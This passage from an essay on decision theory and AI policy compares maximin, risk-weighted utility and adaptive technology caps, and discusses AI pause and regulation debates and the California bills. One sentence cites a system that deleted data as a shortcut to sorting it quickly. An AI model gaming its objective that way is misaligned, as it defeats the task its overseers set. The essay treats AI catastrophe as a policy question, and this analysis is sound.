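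Buchak's formula puts a gamble's outcomes in order from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_n$. It starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each step up from there:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The function $r$ adjusts the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)$ is smaller than $p$, possible gains count for less and the person is risk-averse. Buchak's running example is $r(p) = p^2$, which is equivalent to playing the gamble twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. This is because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. Cubing the probability corresponds to keeping the worst of three plays. As the power rises, the gamble's value falls toward the worst outcome with a nonzero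 probability, so maximin is the extreme case of this kind of caution.

If the three sums of money have values of 0, 1 and 2, squaring gives 1 for A and 0.9901 for B, and 0.02 for C and 0.0121 for D. This matches both popular preferences, A over B and C over D.

The theory isn't partition invariant, though. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are merged into an even chance of 0 or 1, that chance has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarser gamble then offers 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The value has dropped by a fifth, even though the person faces the same prospects.

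A better number for the merged outcome wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the right number depends on what else could happen. In this gamble, 3/8 would give the right total, but if the third outcome were −1 instead of 2, the right number would be 1/4. Nobody can choose the number without already knowing the rest of the table.

### The sure million as a whole life

Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. A million dollars isn't a final outcome, for the same reasons that Jones's car isn't. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each sum of money with a spread of possible lives. Without the money, the values of these lives follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Winning $1 million raises the average to 1, and winning $5 million raises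 it to 2.

They chose 0.2 to be generous to Buchak. At that value, life is so predictable that someone without the million has less than a one in three million chance of living as well as they would expect to with it. Even so, squaring now produces a different ranking.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money as the final outcome | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.02 | 0.0121 |
| Whole lives | 0.887 | 0.900 | −0.073 | −0.079 |

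Option A guarantees the person a million but not how their life turns out. When other hazards in that life are included, A's value falls by about 0.11. The value of the gamble, B, falls by only about 0.09 because its outcomes were already spread out. A had been ahead by just 0.01, so B now ranks higher. The theory then recommends B and C, as expected utility does with the same values, and no longer produces the preference it was designed to accommodate.

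More caution doesn't restore the usual pattern. Thoma and Weisberg tried powers from 1 to 10 and found that D overtakes C before A overtakes B. A power of 2 is already extreme, because it means rejecting an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. A larger standard deviation makes A look even worse. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 produce the usual pattern, but then the odds against misfortune wiping out the benefit of the million are about 10²³ to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.19, only powers between 2.5 and 2.6 work. The Allais preferences are very common, so they are unlikely to depend on such a finely tuned attitude to risk.

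Thoma and Weisberg consider the reply that people don't think about their whole lives when they choose a gamble. They see a guaranteed improvement of one unit, and perhaps they may decide for themselves where to stop describing outcomes. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that anyone evaluating risks has to stop somewhere and treat what lies beyond as a black box. Thoma and Weisberg answer that this makes the advice of Buchak's theory depend on framing. The same person will care in some other decision about the interest rate on the million, or about a disease that would keep the winner from enjoying it. And if limited brainpower forces people to use small worlds, they would do better to use expected utility there, since it gives the same answer in small and grand worlds. Buchak herself notes that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend nearly the same choices in the grand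 world.

The other reply is that the spread should shrink as wealth grows, because rich people can absorb setbacks that would ruin others. With standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three sums, B still scores higher than A, by 0.945 to 0.944. Other combinations recover the usual preferences, but only within a narrow range and with fairly extreme caution. They would also do so for the wrong reason, because A was supposed to be attractive for its guarantee of a million dollars, not for the financial security that comes afterward.

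Buchak responded in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) with models that use a smaller ratio between the values of the two prizes, or lopsided distributions instead of the bell curve. She also suggested that the spread might grow with wealth, because money opens up new possibilities. In *No escape from Allais* (2019), Thoma and Weisberg list technical and philosophical problems with both replies. In their original paper, they allow that other risk functions or more realistic distributions might do better, so the figures of 0.887 and 0.900 are evidence against one way of modelling a life but don't refute the theory.

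### What maximin needs

Maximin does much worse on the same test. The calculations in *Risk writ large* let the value of a life range from −5 to 5, and each of the four gambles gives every level some chance, however small. Maximin would therefore value all four at −5, so it would no longer rank a sure million above an 89 percent chance of nothing.

There is one way to merge scenarios without changing maximin's verdict. The lowest point in a country is the lowest of its provinces' lowest points, and likewise

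$$\min_{s}\, u(a,s) = \min_{B}\ \min_{s \in B}\, u(a,s)$$

So merging scenarios leaves an action's worst outcome unchanged if the merged column uses the action's lowest value among those scenarios. An average can hide that value, just as the average height of each province can hide the country's lowest point. The table below again merges scenarios 1 and 3, leaves the escape column unchanged, and shows three ways of filling in the merged column.

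| Value used for the merged column | Proceed | Pause | Worst outcome of proceeding | Worst outcome of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its most likely member | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Its average | 96.7 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Its worst member | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility values an outcome by the average of the futures it covers, and maximin values it by the worst of them. But people usually imagine a pause in its most likely form, in which research stops and life carries on much as it does now, and that is how the 60 was chosen. "Pause, and things stay as they are" covers every future in which nobody builds more advanced AI for the time being, including some in which people die out. Maximin therefore has to value a pause as extinction.

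The typical value is never lower than the worst one, so this mistake always makes the option described in less detail look better than it should. In the two-scenario table, that option is the pause, because only "proceed" is split into separate outcomes to show the possibility of a fatal escape. Splitting only "pause", to show the plague, would make proceeding look better instead.

The same mistake can distort the results of maxmin expected utility. The merged column's average depends on each forecaster's probabilities, so no single number is right for all of them. If everyone uses 100 and 60, forecaster C becomes indistinguishable from forecaster A, who also puts the chance of escape at 10 percent but expects no pandemic. With A, B and C admitted, the detailed table favoured proceeding by 50 to 41. The coarse one favours pausing by 55 to 50 because it leaves out C's concern about pandemics.

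Valuing every outcome by the worst case it contains is consistent, but nobody makes decisions that way. Savage remarks that no one who would cross a street to greet a friend can regard their own death as infinitely bad. Someone who strictly followed maximin would see that they could die whether they crossed or stayed, so they would have no reason to choose either.

### Which policy is the status quo?

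A defender of the pause might object that the dangers hidden in the status quo exist anyway, so only what a policy adds to them should count. This objection resembles the reply that a million dollars is an improvement whatever else happens. Applying it means taking the pause as the baseline in the four-scenario table and subtracting its value from the value of proceeding in each scenario. The second row of the table below uses proceeding as the baseline instead.

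| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeding, compared with a pause | +40 | −50 | +90 | 0 | −50 |
| Pausing, compared with proceeding | −40 | +50 | −90 | 0 | −90 |

A baseline's own worst change is always 0. If the pause is the baseline, maximin favours the pause, because the worst change from proceeding is −50. If proceeding is the baseline, maximin favours proceeding, because the worst change from pausing is −90. Whenever each policy is worse than the other in at least one scenario, maximin favours whichever one people call the status quo. Minimax regret compares the two shortfalls directly, so its recommendation doesn't depend on the label.

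Drechsler derives a similar result in a formal model. She assumes that the status quo is certain and that people dislike being unsure which consequences an action would have in a given scenario. These assumptions, which she describes as weak, are enough to produce status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the existing option. She suggests that the model can make this bias look rational. Treating the status quo as certain may be fair when someone is deciding whether to keep a familiar job, but it isn't for a choice about AI, because both policies have uncertain consequences over the coming decades.

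It is also unclear which policy counts as the status quo. A pause would keep the technology roughly as it is. But companies are already building more capable systems, and stopping them would take a binding agreement among states that have never made one like it, so continued development could just as well be called the status quo.

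## The legal argument that maximin favours regulating AI

Lawyers know worst-case reasoning mainly as the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody can say how likely they are. The principle became popular in international and environmental law, and maximin is one way to make it precise. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) called AI "a prime example" of a technology suited to a maximin strategy. He was defending early safety laws, including a bill then awaiting the California governor's signature, and he did not ask for a halt.

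### Are the probabilities good enough to act on?

Tokson was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had published a few weeks earlier in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue from the principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government acts on a forecaster's probability, someone has to be able to justify that number to the public, and they think nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI.

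In their view, past cases don't help estimate the risk, because nothing comparable has happened. There is also no theory to calculate it from. Asteroids do have one, and scientists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

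Track records can't show which group to believe, because a habit of exaggerating very small risks is undetectable in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, both would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

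Tokson describes this position as advice to ignore catastrophic risks from AI, which overstates it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments should act, and they favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to this claim too, so they can't be confident in it. The criticism is fair, especially as they left their reasons for the claim to a future essay.

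Tokson replies that estimates of extinction risk are rough but not baseless. He divides the danger into steps, each with precedents, and says that forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is relevant to whether it could surpass them generally. As a precedent for AI not doing what people want, he cites a system that was trained to sort data quickly and found that the quickest way was to delete it. Another precedent is that humans and invasive animals have driven many species extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered animal extinctions and concluded that they are not evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tokson doesn't estimate the probability of any step himself, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

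### Tokson's argument as a table

His case for maximin can be set out in five premises, the last of which he doesn't state.

1. Nobody can measure the probabilities of AI's good and bad effects precisely.
2. There is a substantial risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. When both of these hold, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst outcome.
4. Regulation reduces the danger of catastrophe.
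5. Regulation can't itself lead to anything as bad.

It follows that governments should regulate now instead of waiting for better evidence. Tokson gives no values, but numbers like these fit his description.

| | AI would be safe without new rules | AI would cause a catastrophe without new rules | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't regulate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulate | 90 | 80 | 80 |

The fourth premise is too weak to support the 80. If regulation only makes a catastrophe less likely, the catastrophe can still happen, and the worst outcome is 0 in both rows. Maximin then ranks the two options equally, however much safer the rules make people. Tokson's conclusion follows only if regulation rules the catastrophe out. He calls the California bill "a small step in the right direction", but under maximin a step that leaves the worst outcome unchanged is no better than no step.

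The second premise is also in some tension with maximin. Tokson supports it with a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. He needs that estimate to show that the danger is serious, but maximin makes no use of it. Evidence that people can estimate the risk weakens the case for choosing policies as if they couldn't.

Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think the benefits it blocks probably outweigh AI's harms. The concession is sensible, but it relies on cost-benefit analysis. Maximin would still favour regulation if it were worth only 1 in each column, because the worst payoff without regulation is 0.

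### What happened to the California bill

According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Maria Bustamante writes that the state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it substantially in August on advice from industry, and both houses then approved it.

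Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, thirteen days after Tokson's essay appeared. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the veto and Narayanan and Kapoor's views as examples of a similar philosophy, that regulators should wait for empirical evidence.

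A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called it a "pared-back successor" in *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Most of it took effect in January 2026. According to StateScoop, the law requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A company can meet these requirements while building more capable models about as fast as before.

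### Sunstein's conditions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin more cautiously. He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suited situations where the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could end up with something unacceptable under the other options. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, based a version of the precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threat has to be realistic.

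Sunstein thinks it is too restrictive to require that people care little about gains. If people can remove a danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they obviously should, and the argument for maximin becomes trivial. The policies people fight over usually require them to give up something substantial.

Sunstein himself thinks that, when probabilities are unknown, maximin makes most sense if one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely significant losses. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing probabilities, as long as they know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose that a new technology, compared with banning it, could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin recommends the ban,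 but Sunstein would consider rejecting that advice if a $10 million loss isn't very serious.

He also worries that a society facing many possible catastrophes might spend so much on eliminating one of unknown probability that it has nothing left for an extremely bad but not catastrophic hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring. He thinks regulators should look at best cases too, because these "may promise miracles". He writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

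Even so, Sunstein includes AI among the problems that could justify strong precautions. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He doesn't specify which measures should apply to AI.

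His conditions support Tokson's case for modest rules, provided that the rules prevent a catastrophe, because little is lost by adopting them. They support a long pause much less strongly. In the original two-scenario table, if AI would have stayed under control, the outcome of pausing is 40 points out of 100 worse than that of proceeding, which many people would call an extremely significant loss.

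### Phillips-Robins on indeterminacy

Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects maximin altogether for such problems. He still takes catastrophes seriously, and proposes that US federal agencies report every year on the extreme risks relevant to their work. He wants them to evaluate policies with cost-benefit analysis, backed by an argument in words when the numbers rest on tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

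He denies that policymakers are ever without probabilities. When someone decides whether to eat out during an outbreak, either choice amounts to a bet on how dangerous it is. Governments also make a bet when they choose to do nothing.

Responding to the economist Milton Friedman's version of this argument, Sunstein says that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his own two Labradors. Dogs make decisions about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean they know the odds. Similarly, a government that chose to pause in the two-scenario table would be acting as if the chance of escape were above 44 percent, but a government that followed maximin with no estimate at all would make the same choice. Phillips-Robins shows that policymakers can't avoid choosing, but they can choose without having a probability in mind.

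His other objection is that the precautionary principle gives no definite guidance when every option carries extreme risks. Research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, and missile defence might make nuclear war less deadly or provoke it. AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, so he argues that we can't use the principle to determine whether building it is more dangerous than refraining.

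This is right about a loosely worded principle that forbids any serious risk, since it would forbid both options. Maximin gives a clearer answer because it compares how bad the risks are. Losing cures for terrible diseases would be a great harm, but human extinction would be worse, so on Phillips-Robins's own description of AI, maximin recommends not building it. The two options tie only if going without AI could also end in extinction, as in the pandemic scenario. Maximin also gives a clear answer in his example of a new heart drug, although he thinks it is a bad one. The drug would save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions, so maximin rejects it.

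Phillips-Robins has a stronger version of the objection, which doesn't require a catastrophe on each side. A policymaker preparing for a pandemic has many possible measures, but none rules out disaster. They all have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one. This is the difficulty with Tokson's fourth premise, and it applies to most safety rules, because they make accidents rarer but not impossible.

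### A catastrophe that regulation makes likelier

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk contradicts Tokson's fifth premise. They described how restrictions could backfire in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons, they argue, because these require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would need increasingly severe controls, such as licences for new models and limits on openly released ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat all these controls, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them and neglected other defences.

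We can rerun Tokson's argument with this as a third scenario. We assume that its outcome without regulation is worth 70, because people would have had to strengthen their defences as AI spread. If the failure of the controls kills everyone, the worst outcome of regulating drops from 80 to 0, and the two options tie under maximin. If it leaves a few survivors, in a world worth 10, maximin still favours regulation by 10 to 0.

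The 2026 essay supports only the milder version. It is about misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and does not claim that a failure of controls would cause extinction. The 2024 essay claimed a danger severe enough to produce a tie but gave no mechanism. To overturn Tokson's conclusion on his own terms, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that the mechanism they describe could cause extinction.

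They don't expect every rule to backfire. The 2026 essay counts voluntary evaluations of models before release as relatively mild interventions that, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. It also lists transparency and auditing as measures both sides of the debate support. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI a transformative technology and writing, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They still want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. Their objections now apply much more to strict controls than to the kind of law Tokson was defending.

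### Light rules and a long halt

Some current proposals go far beyond that kind of law. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. On the group's blog, Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown lasting many years. Lifland quotes an objection from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That danger arises if a halt leaves some states free to continue. Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

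Tokson's single row for "regulate" can't represent both a reporting requirement and a halt that binds everyone for many years. The table below separates the two. It also separates AI catastrophes that safety tests would catch from those they would miss, and includes the pandemic that only more advanced AI would stop. The values are again invented, and the halt has the same values as the pause in the earlier tables.

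| | Safe AI | Danger that tests catch | Danger that tests miss | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Light rules | 98 | 90 | 0 | 88 |
| Long halt | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Maximin's recommendation depends on which of these columns people include.

| Scenarios included | Worst outcome with no new rules | Worst outcome with light rules | Worst outcome with a long halt | Maximin favours |
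|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, danger that tests catch | 0 | 90 | 50 | Light rules |
| The same, plus danger that tests miss | 0 | 0 | 50 | Long halt |
| The first two, plus pandemic | 0 | 88 | 0 | Light rules |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | None of them |

Including the pandemic removes the halt's advantage, as before, but barely affects the case for light rules, because they hardly delay AI. The wide framing is therefore an objection to a long halt but not to a law like SB 53.

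Even in the narrow framing, light rules have a different weakness, which is that they fail if AI is dangerous in a way that tests miss. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security is more serious, since it suggests that the rules might lead people to overlook a danger they would otherwise have noticed. If that led to extinction, light rules would have contributed to the catastrophe, though AI would still have caused it.

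A strict follower of maximin could still object to even the shortest delay by imagining a pandemic for which the cure arrives a week too late. Dismissing that scenario requires a test for excluding far-fetched ones. Using probabilities makes the difference between the policies clear. If such a pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year, a two-week delay adds a risk of about 1 in 26,000, while a fourteen-year halt adds about 1 in 70.

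When all four scenarios are included, minimax regret also breaks the tie, in favour of light rules. Their largest shortfall is 50, in the scenario where tests miss the danger, compared with 90 for each of the other policies.

Ordinary expected utility can also support light rules. If only the first two scenarios in the table are considered, light rules beat having no new rules when the chance of a danger that tests would catch is above about 2.2 percent. If light rules lower the score by a tenth of a point instead of two points when AI is safe, a chance of about 0.1 percent is enough. A long halt still needs a chance of about 44 percent. Tokson could therefore have defended a light law without maximin, even with quite low estimates of the danger. Supporters of a long halt who accept only low estimates need maximin more.

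## A worst-case proof for capping the speed of AI

Governments could let AI advance but limit its speed, a middle course between a light reporting law and a halt of many years. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that a cap on a technology's growth that the regulator adjusts as it learns has the best worst-case result of any policy in their model. Their worst case covers almost anything companies might learn or want, but the model treats the danger of the technology itself as an ordinary probability.

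### Learning by scaling and by waiting

In the model, a company decides in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology, and can never return to a lower level. The technology is either good or harmful. Taking it further increases society's gain if it is good and society's loss if it is harmful. Without the technology, society's payoff is zero in both cases. Everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is good.

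The following example is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. There is one period, and the company either builds the technology or doesn't. Building is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −20 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is good is 60 percent. The expected value of building is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

so society would prefer the company not to build.

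With more periods, people can learn more before they commit. Scaling up shows what the technology does, but nobody can undo the step if the technology turns out to be harmful. Waiting can also bring information, but it delays any benefits. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since some side effects appear only once a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that earlier work on regulation covered one kind or the other, and they contrast their model with cases where the risks are known, such as the economist Charles Jones's growth model.

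The company's payoff $u$ depends on society's payoff $v$:

$$u(\theta, l) = g\big(v(\theta, l)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the scenario, good or harmful, and $l$ is the level of the technology. The function $g$ is increasing and convex (its slope never falls as $v$ rises), and $g(0) = 0$. So the company gives gains at least as much weight, relative to losses, as society does. It might escape some of the harm or capture an outsized share of the benefits. A company that receives the full gain of 10 but bears only a quarter of the harm has payoffs of 10 and −5, so it expects to make 4 and builds.

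The regulator can tax, subsidize or forbid any path the company might take. It never knows more than the company does, and it doesn't know how the company learns or which $g$ describes the company's preferences.

### How the cap adapts

To set the cap, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what the regulator would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The best plan gives a level for each period, which can depend on what the regulator has learned by then. That level, $\bar\ell_t$, becomes the cap. The charge for choosing level $\ell_t$ in period $t$ is then

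$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar\ell_t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the one-period example the cap is zero. A two-period version adds a second year, whose payoffs count for 0.9 times as much, and a safety test that reports at the end of the first year. There is a 60 percent chance that the result is favourable and raises the probability of a good technology to 80 percent. Otherwise that probability falls to 30 percent. Building at once is worth −2 in the first year and −1.8 in the second, or −3.8 in total. Building after a favourable result is worth 4 before discounting, so waiting and building only in that case is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.16. The cap is therefore zero in the first year, and in the second the regulator lifts it if the result is favourable and keeps it otherwise. A temporary pause can be one stage of an adaptive cap.

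### Why no other policy guarantees more

The regulator looks for the policy $\phi$ whose lowest expected payoff is highest, across every learning process $\mathcal{F}$ and every company preference $u$ that the model allows:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \min_{\mathcal{F},\,u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \beta^{t-1}\, v(\theta, \ell_t)\right]$$

The company chooses each $\ell_t$ in response to the policy, and $\beta$ discounts later periods. Theorem 1 states that the adaptive cap solves this problem. The cap also solves the easier problem in which the regulator knows what the company wants but not how it learns.

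The proof starts with a limit on what any policy could guarantee. The company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then every policy leads to a path the regulator could have chosen directly, so no policy can do better than direct control.

It remains to show that the cap never does worse than that. If the company goes right up to the cap, society gets exactly the direct-control result. If the company stays below, it has a reason, such as bad news or the chance to learn more before taking an irreversible step. The key inequality compares a lower level of technology with a higher one:

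$$V_{\text{low}} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{high}}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{g'(0)}\Big(U_{\text{low}} - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{high}}]\Big)$$

$V$ and $U$ are the expected payoffs of society and the company, and $g'(0)$ is the slope of $g$ just above zero. If the company does better at the lower level, the right side is positive, so the left side is too, and society also does better. Because the company underrates harm, any reason strong enough to make it hold back would be more than strong enough for society. Most of the proof extends this comparison to many periods, where holding back is also valuable because it keeps options open.

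A tax could not give the same guarantee, because for any finite tax there is some company that would gain enough from building to pay it even when society's expected payoff is negative. For the company with payoffs of 10 and −5, a tax of 5 on building would work, because the company would then build only if the chance of a good technology were above two-thirds, which is exactly when society gains on average. If the company's gains were instead three times society's, its payoffs would be 30 and −5. At a 60 percent chance of a good technology, it would expect to make 16 before the tax, so it would pay the tax and build, with an expected loss of 2 for society.

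In the one-period example, the cap keeps society's payoff at zero even if the company has privately discovered that the technology is good, so society misses out on the gain of 10. A regulator who knew what the company wanted could have used the tax and kept that gain. Theorem 1 concerns only the worst case, so another policy with the same guarantee may do better on average.

### Why the regulator would keep the cap

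A cap does little good if companies expect the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to a different policy would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A policy can fail this test in several ways. A company might speed up or slow down to influence later policy. The regulator might rule out some kinds of company by watching how companies behave, and then no longer need a measure designed for them. Or the technology might grow to a point where the regulator no longer wants to follow through.

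When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent policy with the full guarantee, apart from versions that differ only in payments that don't affect the company's choices (Theorem 2).

The first step of the proof is to show that any policy with the full guarantee must have the same hard cap and can't charge a company more for going up to the cap than for stopping short. The policy could charge less, which would reward scaling up, but that might persuade a company that has received bad news to carry on. The regulator would do better to flatten the payments, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call "ironing". Repeating this from the last period back to the first removes every reward and leaves only the cap.

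Both theorems still hold if delay gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. A harmful technology can then turn into a good one, at a rate that is lower when its scale is larger. The regulator includes this in its planning problem and sets the cap from the new solution.

### The earlier tax and quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already studied a version in which companies learn only by developing the technology. There the best guarantee comes from an upfront fixed tax and a hard quota on development. Below the quota, further research incurs no extra tax, so the company responds fully to what it learns. At the quota, it has to stop regardless of what it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which businesses test new products under relaxed rules within set limits.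 By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology.

The quota protects against what the paper calls weak optimism, when a company is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the learning process that does society the most damage without a quota, the company learns nothing at first. After that, bad news could arrive at any point, at a rate that makes its absence just reassuring enough for the company to continue. If society is sufficiently more risk-averse than the company, the expected loss grows without limit as the maximum level of development rises. A tax that rises steeply enough also prevents this, but a constant tax rate may not.

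Unlike the 2026 paper, the 2024 paper counts tax revenue as a benefit to the regulator, which can change the decision. In the one-period example, building is worth −2 to society and 4 to the company that bears a quarter of the harm. The 2024 method adds these to get 2, so the quota allows building and the fixed tax takes the company's entire expected gain of 4. The 2026 method counts only the −2 and sets the cap at zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator can give revenue a lower weight, and in this example the quota drops to zero if a unit of revenue counts for less than half a unit of social benefit. A low weight seems right when the possible harm is extinction, because tax revenue can't compensate anyone for that.

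### Which outcomes the worst case covers

The adaptive cap is a worst-case policy in a limited sense, because the 2026 model treats different kinds of uncertainty differently.

| Part of the problem | How the model treats it |
|---|---|
| What the company learns, and when | Worst case, over every process that tells it at least as much as the regulator knows |
| What the company wants | Worst case, over every preference with a convex $g$ |
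| Whether the technology is harmful | One probability, which everyone shares at the start |
| How much good or harm it does | Known for each level |
| What the regulator will learn | A known process |
| The world without the technology | Worth zero in both scenarios |

In the 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in a regulator who averages over its own uncertainty but prepares for the worst about a company's. But the model uses a single shared probability for whether AI is dangerous, the question on which forecasters disagree so widely.

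If the regulator also considered a range of probabilities, the rule would become maxmin expected utility, and the regulator would act on the most pessimistic probability. In the one-period example, the cap would rise above zero only if the lowest probability considered for a good technology were above two-thirds. Plain maximin would keep the cap at zero until harm had been completely ruled out, since building is worth −20 at worst and not building is always worth zero.

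That certain zero makes forgoing the technology look as safe as pausing did in the two-scenario table. This is fine if every payoff measures a change from a world without the technology, because a danger that the technology doesn't affect lowers both options' payoffs equally and cancels out. But if the technology reduces some other danger, the payoff for building has to include that benefit. The model allows this, since society's payoff at each level can be an average over many possible events, including pandemics. So the theorems hold whether or not the payoffs count the technology's effects on other dangers, but the level of the cap can differ.

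### When the technology prevents other losses

Suppose that the technology in the one-period example also prevents losses from other causes worth 5, whether or not it turns out to be harmful itself. Building is now worth 15 if the technology is good and −15 if it is harmful. The expected value is

$$0.6 \times 15 - 0.4 \times 15 = 3$$

so the cap lifts. Nothing has changed in the odds or in the harm that the technology does.

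When waiting would bring information, the protection has to be larger to justify building at once. In the two-year version, protection worth 5 a year makes building at once worth 5.7 and waiting for the test worth 4.86. Protection worth 4 a year would lift the cap in the one-period example, but here it makes building at once worth 3.8 and waiting worth 4.32. The regulator should then wait, even though building would do more good than harm on average.

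Whether Theorem 1 still applies depends on how the company's payoff reflects the protection. The model requires that payoff to be a convex function of society's total, which now includes the protection. The table shows how likely a good technology must be for building to be worthwhile, for society and for three possible companies.

| | Payoff if good | Payoff if harmful | Building pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
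| Society | 15 | −15 | 50% |
| Company that counts the protection and bears a quarter of society's loss | 15 | −3.75 | 20% |
| Company that ignores the protection and bears a quarter of the harm | 10 | −5 | 33% |
| Company that ignores the protection and bears all the harm | 10 | −20 | 67% |

The company that counts the protection meets the requirement. It holds back only when the chance of a good technology is below 20 percent, and at those odds society wants it to hold back too. Society's expected payoff is at least 3 whatever this company learns. The payoff is exactly 3 if the company learns nothing, and it rises to 9 if the company learns the truth, because it then builds the technology only if it is good.

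The company that ignores the protection and bears all the harm doesn't meet the requirement. At a 60 percent chance it expects to lose 2, so it doesn't build, and society misses an expected gain of 3. Lifting the cap doesn't help, because removing a limit gives the company no reason to build. A subsidy of 5 for building would fix this by raising the company's payoffs to 15 and −15, the same as society's. Theorem 2 excludes such rewards only because it assumes that no company is more cautious than society.

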